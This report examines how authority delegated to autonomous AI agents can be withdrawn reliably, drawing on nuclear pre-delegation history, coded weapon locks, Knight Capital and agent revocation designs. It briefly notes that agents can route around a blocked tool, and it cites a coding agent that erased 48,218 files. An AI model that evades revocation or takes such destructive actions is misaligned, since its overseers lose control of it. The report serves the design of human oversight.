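# Making authority delegated to autonomous agents reliably revocable

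## What it takes to withdraw authority given in advance

Standing authority is permission to act, given in advance, that lasts until it expires or someone withdraws it. James Waddell, captain of the Confederate raider CSS *Shenandoah*, held such authority near the end of the American Civil War. He had orders to destroy the New England whaling fleet and almost no way to consult the people who gave them. Robert E. Lee surrendered in Virginia in April 1865. Ten weeks later, on 19 June, James Bulloch, who had bought the ship for the Confederate navy, wrote to warn Waddell that European powers no longer recognised his crew as belligerents. From 22 to 28 June, while the letter was still on its way, the crew captured two dozen ships in the far north, as Smithsonian magazine's *A Confederate Raider Fired the Final Shots of the Civil War* recounts.

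People grant authority in advance when asking at the time would be too slow or might be impossible. The best-known military form is pre-delegation, standing authority to use force under stated conditions without a fresh decision from the top. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, trace its use for American nuclear weapons, beginning with instructions that President Eisenhower partly wrote himself. An attack could come quickly and by surprise, and only specially trained people could handle the weapons. An attack might also kill the president or cut communications with the forces, who would then have to rely on orders written beforehand. The idea is much older than nuclear weapons. For centuries, navies sent captains to sea with instructions for whatever might happen out of reach of home. Feaver and Geers also call pre-delegation "essentially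 free" compared with the cost of communications that could survive any attack.

Much the same reasons apply to an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts or other agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes how the user typically states a goal and the agent picks the concrete operations as it gathers information. Nobody can approve the exact steps beforehand because they aren't yet known, and approving each one as it comes would lose most of the speed. Feaver and Geers anticipated this problem in the defence of computer networks. They thought some of the authority to respond would have to be automatic, because the damage is often complete before a commander has collected any evidence.

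Revocation is the withdrawal of authority before it would have ended by itself. Expiry is the end of authority at a set time or condition, with no message needed. A recall is an order to forces already in motion to stop or turn back, and it concerns movement more than permission. A commander can recall a patrol without changing its standing orders, or revoke an authority that no one is using.

Feaver and Geers say one advantage of pre-delegation is that a president can reassert control once communications return. They later concede that this would be difficult in a rapidly unfolding crisis. A right to withdraw authority is easy to write down, but using it requires working communications, and pre-delegation exists for cases where those have failed.

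### Authority and ability

Authority is permission to act, while ability is having the codes, weapons or access needed to act. The American president has the authority to launch a nuclear strike but not the ability. Air University's *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization* explains that the president can order a strike but has no button that launches one, and depends on the military to carry out the order.

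A commander with pre-delegated authority needs both the permission and the means to order a launch. The arrangement has to work when communication with Washington is cut off, so a lock that opens only with a code from Washington would defeat it. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander must hold everything required for a launch order, and can therefore make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain. If the president revokes the authority by message alone, the commander loses the permission but keeps the means, and only the commander's integrity prevents an unauthorised order.

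The same failure can occur in software without any disloyalty. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, stopped using an order-handling function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, still able to trade. In July 2012 a technician installing an update missed one of eight servers, and on 1 August incoming orders triggered the old function on that server. Knight made four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US market regulator.

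Zhou and Zhang distinguish the tools an agent can invoke from the operations its user allows. They observe that an agent whose request times out may split the request or switch tools. Similarly, if someone blocks one tool without cancelling the task, the agent may find another way to do it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that, under the common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but a person who has presented the agent as authorised stays bound to anyone who deals with it in good faith and has not heard of the change. The agent's counterparties therefore need to be told of the withdrawal too. *Delegation Rights* (2026) calls for revocation that invalidates the agent's credentials (the digital keys a service checks) and stops pending work, while the user keeps the underlying account. It argues that without this kind of revocation, delegation starts to resemble handing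 the account over.

### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear planners faced the problem of withdrawing authority as part of a larger one, which was to make weapons always launch on a proper order and never launch without one. Arceneaux, a scholar at the University of Colorado, calls this by its standard name, the always/never dilemma, because many measures that help with one half hurt the other. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than they control conventional forces. They argue that pre-delegation helps with "always" but weakens "never" and civilian control. Arceneaux is even more wary of commands that give lower-level officers the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis, because he thinks this endangers stability between the two sides.

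A means of revoking authority creates its own risks. An enemy can disarm crews with a forged message if they stop on anything that looks like a stop order, or by jamming the radio if they stop whenever they lose contact. Requiring strict proof of a stop order before crews stop prevents both, but makes it more likely that a genuine order takes effect too late.

How much of this applies to software depends on what people lose when the software does nothing. Feaver and Geers doubted that cyber attacks posed the dilemma in its nuclear form, since a country could survive a slow response. Burak Oktenli, writing in 2026 for the Modern War Institute at West Point, wants autonomous military systems to pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive in time. This deliberately weakens the guarantee that the system will always act when needed, which is much easier to accept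 for an agent that files reports than for a battery defending a ship against missiles.

### The steps of a withdrawal

For a withdrawal to work, someone has to notice the problem, and someone entitled to end the authority has to decide to do so and send the order. The holder then has to receive the order, verify that it is genuine, and comply. Finally, someone has to deal with any actions already under way.

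Knight failed at the start of this sequence. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30 on the morning of the failure, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails naming a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in one account, but that account mixed trades from several sources, and the monitoring screen raised no automatic alarm and lagged under the load. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading.

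Designs for agent software tend to focus on what happens after the decision to revoke. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of many agents, includes a procedure that starts when the source of authority revokes it. The control software marks every delegation below that point invalid and notifies the running agents. They stop new work, cancel or contain what is in progress, and report any agent they cannot reach. The procedure records how long the order took to spread and what finished first, and it calls in people if the process overruns a declared limit. This is careful engineering, but it would have done little for Knight, which spent most of its 45 minutes noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

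Waddell's crew had the opposite problem, because the news reached them but they did not accept it. The whalers they captured told them of Lee's surrender, and the ship's executive officer wrote in his diary that he did not believe a word of it. Raiding formally ended only on 2 August, when a British vessel brought news that nobody aboard could dispute. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant on the Philippine island of Lubang, dismissed leaflets and family letters as enemy tricks for almost three decades after 1945. He surrendered in 1974, after his former commanding officer flew in to relieve him in person. His ghostwriter later wrote that Onoda had known the war was over, which would make his case a failure to comply. Suspicion was not foolish in itself in either case, since an enemy might well send a false report of defeat.

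The revocation window is the time between a decision to withdraw authority and the last act taken under it. If Bulloch's letter counts as such a decision, Waddell's window lasted nine days. It ended because he turned south after 28 June, fearing that the Bering Strait would freeze behind him. The conclusive news reached him five weeks later.

Withdrawing authority can take more than obedience to a stop order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gunnery Officer* describes a US Navy practice in which a gun crew follows "cease fire" with a report on the barrel. "Bore clear" means that no round remains in the gun, and "bore foul" means that something does and the gun is not safe. By contrast, Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command cited by the Congressional Research Service (2024), said there was no way to reverse an order for immediate nuclear response. He estimated that land-based missiles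 would fire two minutes after the war room executed such an order, and submarines after 15.

With software, what a withdrawal can still prevent depends on how far each operation has gone. Zhou and Zhang note that revoking access blocks future reads of a file, but stopping a request that a service has already accepted requires that service's cooperation, and no one can recall information from a recipient who already has it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, construct a case in which an agent places a message in a queue and reserves something with an outside provider before its authority is withdrawn. The controller then receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's credential and sees the local process exit, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the transaction. Zhu and Wang want someone to establish quiescence,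 in which nothing started under the withdrawn authority is still running or can still take effect.

### Counting the acts

A rough sum shows which of these delays matter most:

acts after trouble starts = rate of action × (time to notice + time to decide + time to deliver + time to comply) + acts already committed

The formula is this report's simplification. It assumes that acts occur at a steady rate and that the steps happen one after another. Delivery includes checking that the order is genuine. Timing starts when the trouble starts, before the revocation window opens, because harm can occur before anyone decides to revoke. An act counts when it takes effect, so an artillery shell counts when it lands. The numbers in the table are invented.

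| | Gun crew | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of action | 6 shells a minute | 300 actions a minute |
| Time to notice | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Time to decide | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time to deliver | 20 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Time to comply | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| Total time | 120 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Rate × time | 12 shells | 465 actions |
| Already committed | 2 shells in the air | 40 jobs in outside queues |
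| Total | 14 shells | 505 actions |

The agent gets its stop order ten times faster than the gun crew but still does far more before it stops. Making delivery and compliance instantaneous would prevent 15 of its 505 actions, whereas halving the time to notice the problem would prevent 150. For the gun crew, either change would prevent three shells from being fired. Faster stop signals are worth having, but once a signal takes two seconds, speeding it up further helps little. The remaining gains come from faster detection, quicker decisions and a lower rate of action.

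Real rates can be far higher than the invented one. Knight averaged roughly 1,500 trades a second. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* (2026) cites a developer's since-deleted Reddit post, which said a coding agent had erased 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. A person who needed 90 seconds to notice and decide to stop it would have saved about 6,000 of them.

The sum counts acts but doesn't measure the harm they cause. Fourteen shells may kill people, while 505 edits to a document may be undone in a minute. Oktenli also warns that steps which each look permissible can add up to something destructive. The sum's last term is also often unknown. Where evidence is missing, Zhu and Wang's method returns "indeterminate", which reflects the uncertainty better than entering a zero would. An agent that hands work to ten others multiplies the rate of acts, and the order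 withdrawing its authority then has further to travel.

### Two ways to fail

One way revocation can fail is that nobody can withdraw the authority in time. In the extreme case, the agent finishes the whole task before the order arrives, so the power to revoke has no practical effect. Oktenli describes the commander in this situation as owning the consequence of a decision that was never the commander's.

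Withdrawal can also fail by doing harm itself. Knight suffered both failures in one morning. While the faulty server was still trading, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which set off Power Peg on those as well. Zhu and Wang describe a less obvious case, in which one remote worker serves two clients and one client withdraws. Shutting the worker down destroys the other client's legitimate work, but leaving it running may let the withdrawn authority continue under the other client's name. A gun crew that ceases fire on a mistaken order during an attack has failed on the "always" side of the old dilemma.

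Guarding against one of these two failures makes the other more likely, because the quickest way to stop sooner is to decide on less evidence. The SEC's remedy for Knight was to settle part of the question beforehand, with clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such guidance also has to provide a safe state, a condition in which people can leave a stopped system without causing further harm. Waddell had no safe state for his ship. Bulloch's letter warned the crew against going home but gave no specific instructions for the ship, and when they disarmed in August they were fugitives who feared hanging as pirates. They sailed 17,000 miles to Liverpool without resupply, and two men died of illness on the way.

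## How US nuclear pre-delegation was written and withdrawn

American presidents first granted nuclear authority in advance so that air defenders could destroy bombers. In February 1955 a panel led by James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised President Eisenhower to make nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defence. High, fast aircraft were hard to hit, but a nuclear blast could destroy one from nearby. The panel saw little chance of getting the president's permission after detecting a raid and before having to fire, so it recommended "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". It thought the danger to people below was small, because all the air-defence warheads together had about the explosive power of one strategic weapon. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements*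 (2010) traces the first grant to this advice. Much of what the public knows about pre-delegation comes from secret government papers released at the request of the Archive, a private documentation centre.

Eisenhower made the same argument in February 1956, when he asked his advisers to picture a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack, and who would surely use every weapon at hand. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) follows the policy from that meeting to the authorization Eisenhower approved in April, which let air defenders use nuclear weapons, under specified conditions, against an air attack on the United States.

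On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much wider authorization. James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, compared it with the earlier one in September 1958. According to his *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, the new authorization repeated the air-defence provision and added three more. These let commanders use nuclear weapons against an attack by sea, in defence of American forces abroad or in international waters, and in retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States.

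After Eisenhower approved this, the Defense Department still had to write implementing instructions, the State Department had to agree to them, and the president had to approve the result before anyone gained authority. That took until late 1959, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, prepared separate instructions for each commander.

Lay noticed that the draft instructions kept the 1956 air-defence grant in force, although the 1957 authorization was meant to replace it. If a president had cancelled the 1959 instructions, air defenders would therefore have kept the authority they had held since 1956.

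### What the commanders could do

The instructions went to the heads of a few large commands, whom the Joint Chiefs called "Authorizing Commanders". These included the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, and of the European and Atlantic commands (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). Eisenhower said in June 1958 that only six or seven people would read the instructions, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

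A February 1957 draft, quoted in Wellerstein's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (2020), let commanders act without the president if they were unable to obtain a decision or if, in their own judgement, there was no time to get one. The final text for the Strategic Air Command, printed in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, combined these conditions. Commanders could act "when the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit a specific decision" by the president or someone empowered to act for him. A commander with a working telephone line could therefore still decide that the call would take too long.

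The Joint Chiefs set a stricter test for retaliation. The president would normally order it himself, and a commander could act only if immediate communication between the president and the Defense Department had become impossible. Under the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the commander had to identify every possible means of contact in advance and be ready to use them all. He could assume that the United States had been attacked only after establishing that communication was impossible.

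After enough failed calls, the lack of a reply counted as evidence of an attack. Eisenhower had wanted a stricter standard. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he insisted it be "very clear" that a commander knew a nuclear attack had occurred. Censors removed several pages just before the Atlantic clause, and those pages may contain further checks. Under the published wording, though, a commander could mistake a severe enough communications failure for an attack.

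The drafters tried to exclude small incidents by defining an attack as a major assault that immediately and vitally threatened the country or major American forces. Lay found weak points in the definition, such as its example of a single submarine trying to enter a major American port submerged. The drafters also let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. He also warned that once commanders had long-range weapons, a right to strike every element of an attacking force, including those on Soviet territory, would amount to retaliation.

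Eisenhower had similar doubts. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records a meeting on 19 December 1958 at which he imagined an enemy submarine firing two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He asked whether the commander would then decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He also mentioned the USS *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want turned into a major attack. Officials replied that the paper only set out principles, and that each commander's instructions would deal with such cases. Eisenhower did not sign that day and kept the paper to study it.

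In September 1964, McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, summarised the rules for Johnson. They were still essentially the rules of 1959. The table is based on the National Security Archive's account of his memorandum.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers approaching, or submarines about to launch missiles at the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, without consulting the president |
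| Soviet attack on American forces overseas | Make every effort to consult the president. If that failed, or to avert a catastrophic defeat, use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Make every effort to consult the president. If that failed, the head of the Strategic Air Command had instructions to attack Soviet territory |

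A commander's effort to consult had to be "consistent with the preservation of his command", so he could stop trying if he expected to lose his forces while waiting.

Several clauses limited what a commander could do even when the conditions held. Forces based in a friendly country had to comply with any existing agreement with its government. Early wording had required that government's consent in some cases, but the draft no longer did by August 1958. Each commander had to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". The authority lasted only until the commander could communicate with the president or someone empowered to act for him.

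The Atlantic commander's instructions also required him to warn his manned retaliatory forces that "they may be recalled prior to their arrival in the target area". The clause covers only manned forces because, as the National Security Archive notes, nobody could recall a ballistic missile after launch. Bombers took hours to reach their targets, and in that time commanders might regain contact with the president or learn that the supposed attack was an accident. Crews had separate procedures for the recall itself, but the warning let them know that one might come, which made them less likely to dismiss it as an enemy trick.

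### Authority passed further down

Eisenhower worried about how far down the chain of command the authority would pass. In June 1958 he said that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he admitted that a fast response might require more delegation. In December he wanted to be sure that top commanders would not pass it down, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. He also felt that control was weakening as the services moved nuclear weapons to more bases. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed, but said that weapons kept elsewhere might arrive too late.

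Eisenhower's 1957 authorization allowed further delegation "where necessary and appropriate" to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. The draft instructions added the heads of joint task forces and other commands of similar standing.

The evidence that Pacific Command passed the authority down comes mainly from Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the Defense Department and the White House and later leaked the Pentagon Papers. By his account, communications between Washington and the command's headquarters in Hawaii failed for part of every day, so Admiral Harry Felt, who headed the command, could use his delegated nuclear authority during those outages. Felt had in turn authorised the next level of command to act when it lost contact with him, and ships and bases in the western Pacific regularly lost contact with Hawaii.

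At a news conference, Ellsberg also described a much more junior officer, a major at Kunsan in South Korea. According to *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'* (1977), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, the major had 12 planes in 1960, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb, and "felt he could order these planes into action" against targets in Russia and China.

Felt's delegation is plausible, because the 1957 authorization allowed extension to numbered fleets, but it is unclear whether he had the presidential approval that Eisenhower wanted for it. A major ranked far below the lowest permitted level, and Ellsberg reported only that the major believed he had authority, not that he had it in writing. But the major had the aircraft and the bombs, and the coded locks later known as permissive action links were not yet there to prevent him from using them. Revoking Felt's authority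 would not have stopped an officer who had inferred his own.

Some commanders had expected authority before they received it. The Far East Command's *Standing Operating Procedure No. 1 for Atomic Operations* (1956) assumed that its commander would be authorised to use atomic weapons once fighting began on a large enough scale.

Each further grant of authority makes withdrawal harder, first because whoever ends the authority has to know who holds it. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, a law review article, finds that even presidents have not always known which powers they and their predecessors delegated. Secrecy made such ignorance likely for nuclear weapons. Gerald Miller, a retired vice admiral, told a House subcommittee in 1976 that he seriously doubted Eisenhower had made these delegations.

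An order withdrawing the authority must also travel over the communication links whose unreliability was the reason for granting it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each link works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. An order withdrawing one admiral's authority then has a 90 per cent chance of reaching him at once. If he has passed the authority to ten subordinates who can be reached only through his headquarters, the chance that all eleven hear immediately is 0.9^11, or 31 per cent. If each subordinate has authorised three more officers, there are 41 links and the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Repeated messages would eventually reach everyone, but an officer who misses the first is out of contact, which is the condition under which he may use the authority.

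A withdrawal can fail even when the message arrives, if the recipient can't tell whether it applies to him. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge, head of the Continental Air Defense Command, told *U.S. News and World Report* that he could fire atomic rockets at hostile aircraft without asking Washington. The Pentagon had approved the article. A year later it sent a broadly worded message withdrawing permission to discuss the subject. When the *New York Times* repeated the story in October 1958, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles demanded an explanation. According to the National Security Archive, Partridge replied that he had disregarded the message because he couldn't tell whether it covered his command. Quarles sympathised, and the Pentagon issued more precise rules. Little harm followed, because the permission concerned publicity and not weapons. Still, Partridge was a four-star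 general in peacetime who could easily have telephoned to ask, and he kept acting on the permission he already had.

### The case for and the case against

Feaver and Geers argue that the main benefit of pre-delegation is that an enemy cannot disable the whole arsenal by killing the president or cutting communications. Officers who follow instructions written beforehand act legally, because the instructions stand in for the order the president would presumably have given. The alternatives look worse. Presidential succession runs from the vice president through the leaders of Congress to the cabinet, but an attack could kill many of these people at once, and few of the survivors would be ready to manage a nuclear war. Military command could instead pass automatically from the president to the defense secretary and then down through the senior officers, but Feaver and Geers doubt that civilian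 leaders would accept this or that the Supreme Court would uphold it. It could also produce "multiple presidents" if contact with one of these people returned and then failed again. Pre-delegation leaves legal authority with the elected president, who can make the conditions as strict or as loose as he likes.

One argument against pre-delegation is that the commander must already hold everything needed to order a launch, so only his integrity prevents misuse. Another is that commanders and presidents may want different things. An officer about to lose his weapons has a reason to fire them first, whereas a president may accept the loss to keep a war from growing. General Curtis LeMay, head of the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviets massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. The instructions that followed authorised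 a response to an attack, and nothing in the parts now public would allow the strike LeMay described.

Whoever writes the instructions also has to foresee situations that, as Feaver and Geers put it, "can only dimly be imagined". Precise conditions will not fit many of these situations, but loose ones leave too much to interpretation. Disclosing that the arrangement exists gives an enemy less reason to strike at the president, but revealing its details may help the enemy find a way around it.

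Feaver and Geers find the case for pre-delegation much stronger for defensive weapons. An air-defence missile is useful for only a few minutes, and firing one by mistake would probably do less damage than an attack on enemy territory. By this standard, the 1956 grant was easier to justify than the 1957 additions.

Returning authority to the president once contact resumes is simple in theory but would be hard in a fast-moving crisis. Feaver and Geers do not explain why, but the instructions suggest several reasons. The commander's authority ended when communication became possible, which might be some time before either side noticed. By then he might have bombers in the air and know more about the battle than the person calling. If the line failed again, he would have to decide whether he had authority again.

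The caller might also lack the authority to give orders. In March 1964, four months after Kennedy's death, the country had no vice president. A military aide's notes of a White House meeting on the instructions say that if commanders could not reach the president, power would pass to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary. Burr (2012) points out in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that the Speaker of the House was next in line by law. A commander could therefore have received conflicting orders from McNamara and the Speaker, each with some reason to think he was in charge.

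### Why Kennedy and Johnson kept it

On 30 January 1961, ten days after Kennedy took office, Bundy sent him a list of existing policies that needed review. Bundy warned that, under pre-delegation, an officer who faced a large Soviet attack and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place, and they stayed in force through the Berlin crisis of that year and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

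The National Security Archive's chronology gives no reason for Kennedy's decision to keep the arrangement. The danger that had led Eisenhower to delegate the authority remained, and Bundy had not explained in his warning who would order retaliation if the president were dead. Kennedy may also have kept the arrangement partly because doing so required no action.

McNamara went further than Bundy, telling other officials in January 1963 that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest" because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He thought only the president should decide to launch in response to an apparent nuclear attack. But in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve updated instructions, which Johnson understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

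Secrecy made an open review harder. During the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke publicly about pre-delegation, and Johnson denied that any such authority existed. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record.

### What changed in 1968

By 1964 the instructions had a code name, Furtherance. On 14 October 1968, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford asked Johnson to change them. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* briefly records what Clifford said. If an attack on the United States left the president dead or missing, the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked and even if the attack was small or accidental. The orders also called for a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

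Clifford proposed letting commanders make a limited response and strike one country without striking the other. He proposed that they answer a conventional attack with conventional forces. He also wanted two documents instead of one, with the second summarising American agreements with other governments about nuclear weapons. Walt Rostow, by then national security adviser, called the change essential and said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

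The old orders seem to conflict with the 1959 instructions, which had authorised retaliation against "the enemy identified as responsible for the attack". Either someone had changed the wording by 1968, or the war plans gave commanders no way to follow it. Burr offers some support for the second explanation. The first unified American war plan, drawn up in 1960, called for one massive attack on the whole Soviet bloc, including China. A later version let the president spare particular countries, but the 1964 Furtherance instructions apparently did not explicitly direct commanders to spare China. If the second explanation is right, Eisenhower's limit had little effect, because an officer with only one plan to execute would have struck both the Soviet Union and China even if his instructions authorised retaliation against only one of them.

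The new orders Johnson approved could take effect only after all the commanders concerned had been briefed and the Joint Chiefs had then told them to switch. The date they took effect is still secret, but a briefing took place on 4 November, so the old orders, which Johnson's own adviser had called dangerous, stayed in force for at least 20 days after Johnson decided to replace them. The delay did no harm, since nobody had occasion to use the old orders. It was meant to keep some commanders from following the new orders while others still followed the old ones.

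Johnson narrowed the authority but did not end it. The new papers restated that the 1956 air-defence grant was still in effect. For the four commands with the largest nuclear responsibilities, including the Pacific, they also specified how a commander's "personal authority" would pass to someone else if he was unavailable. Eisenhower had worried about authority passing down the chain of command, and by 1968 the instructions explicitly provided for some of this.

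### How the authority ended

The government reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke at least part of the authority that presidents had granted in the 1950s. Feaver and Geers take this from Feaver's 1992 book on civilian control of nuclear weapons, and they do not say whether the government carried out the plan. Research by Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, indicates that pre-delegation continued at least through the late 1980s, which suggests that the government revoked the authority only in part, if at all.

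In the most recent account, Knight-Boyle describes how the US gradually retreated from pre-delegation and finally abandoned it completely. The last formal authority, held by the head of North American air defence, apparently ended in 1992. It had covered the use of low-yield weapons to defend American or Canadian territory, under severe restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. C. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told her that officials had gradually recognised that the risks outweighed the benefits.

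She adds that better technology made the withdrawal possible. In the late 1940s the Strategic Air Command expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 it needed two hours, and readiness, early warning and communications kept improving. Presidents gave up the arrangement as they acquired other ways to get an order to the forces in time. If Eisenhower had revoked it in 1959 without a replacement, he would have reduced the risk of an unauthorised launch but given an enemy more reason to strike Washington.

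The authority to use nuclear weapons and the ability to use them ended at different times. The United States retired its last nuclear air-defence weapons in 1986, according to the National Security Archive, six years before Knight-Boyle's date for the end of the authority to use them. If both dates are right, the commander's authority outlasted the weapons it covered. On submarines, the ability lasted longer. Crews that had lost contact with their superiors could still technically launch their missiles until 1997, when the Defense Department finished fitting coded control devices. Blair later wrote that the Clinton administration rolled back pre-delegation around 1993 but did not collect the codes the military already held.

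Much of this history remains classified. The government has withheld parts of the 1959 instructions, including several full pages of the texts for individual commanders, and has released the 1964 version only with heavy deletions. In 2001 Burr reported that the Defense Department had apparently objected to full release because some of the text related to war plans then in effect. The available papers don't show whether President Nixon kept Johnson's changes, and no public document establishes what happened to the 1976 plan.

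It is also not certain that pre-delegation has ended. Feaver and Geers wrote in 2017 that the public does not know whether any of it survives. Knight-Boyle later concluded that it has ended, based on better evidence than the public had before, including interviews with former officials, but she notes that the details are still heavily classified. Burr raised the possibility in 2012 that plans for keeping the president's successors alive and in contact had replaced it.

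## Authority that ends without a message

An order withdrawing authority may never arrive, so one alternative is to decide beforehand what happens if no message comes. Under such a rule, a locked bomb stays locked, a bomber turns for home and a mine deactivates. An enemy then gains nothing by blocking a stop order, because none is needed, but may gain a good deal by blocking an order to proceed.

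### Coded locks

Early American nuclear weapons had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off. President Truman responded by keeping the bombs in civilian custody. Knight-Boyle recounts that in 1948 Truman told his defense secretary he did not propose "to have some dashing lieutenant colonel decide" when to drop one.

By around 1960, nuclear weapons were deployed with military units, including allied forces in Europe. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, reproduces an account of an American inspection that found a German or Turkish aircraft ready to take off with working weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist on the visit, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

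President Kennedy wondered whether such arrangements "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive, and stopped sending weapons to the European allies until there were plans to fit permissive action links. These links keep a weapon unusable until someone enters the right code. He decided on 6 June 1962 to buy them for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, put the cost at about $23 million and expected the work to be finished in August 1964.

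Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest: stop a deranged individual, meet the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, and make a captured weapon useless. He thought the available hardware would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter the troops. Making captured weapons useless would require a future design that destroyed itself when someone tampered with it.

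Bombs and longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical switch with a preset number. For bombs that could not easily take the switch, technicians would fit a combination lock over the arming-plug socket and keep the plug in a safe that could destroy its contents.

When communications fail, the weapon stays locked and unusable. Wiesner acknowledged this but thought it a small extra burden, because any controlled force already needs a channel for the order to fire, and the unlocking number could be sent over the same channel. He added that, if circumstances demanded, headquarters could release the number to the American custodian in the field, which would restore the readiness and the control "that exists today".

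Under pre-delegation the commander has to hold the code from the start, so the lock can restrain only the people below him. If the codes had been kept at Admiral Felt's headquarters, the bombs on the 12 planes under the major at Kunsan would not have exploded, whatever he believed about his authority.

Handing out a code is also hard to reverse. An officer will still know the code, so withdrawing the ability to unlock the weapon means changing the code in the weapon itself. Bellovin notes that one early type of lock, the Category B, allowed this. But changing the code requires access to the weapon, and headquarters can't send someone to a custodian who is cut off.

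Later locks came closer to Wiesner's fourth aim. Too many wrong codes, or an attempt to bypass the lock, would disable the weapon until the factory rebuilt it. According to a declassified official description on the website President and the Bomb, one type, the Category D, had six six-digit codes, any of which would permit arming. If such a weapon allowed ten guesses (an invented figure), a thief's chance of guessing a valid code would be 10 × 6 / 1,000,000, or about 1 in 17,000. With a single valid code, it would be 1 in 100,000. The extra codes let headquarters unlock different groups of weapons with one transmission, and the designers evidently thought this worth some loss of security.

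The armed services were slow to fit the locks. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey had none during the Cuban missile crisis, so on Kennedy's orders the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. In 1974, during fighting between two NATO members, the defense secretary learned that many battlefield weapons still lacked locks. According to Bellovin, fitting the remaining locks took two more years, and in 1981 about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical ones. The Navy mostly didn't use locks, partly because it couldn't be sure of getting a code to a submarine.

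### The eight zeros

A coded lock keeps the people who hold a weapon from using it only if they don't have the code. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer who later studied nuclear command, said that from 1962 to 1977 the code that unlocked those missiles was 00000000, and that every crew knew it. But the Air Force told Congress that no one had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

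Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the code switches on the launch panel would be set to eight zeros "under normal conditions". A launch is not a normal condition, so this alone does not settle the matter, but the launch checklist had no step for dialling in anything else. A crew member turned a switch, and Blair said that he and thousands of others could attest that the zeros stayed in place.

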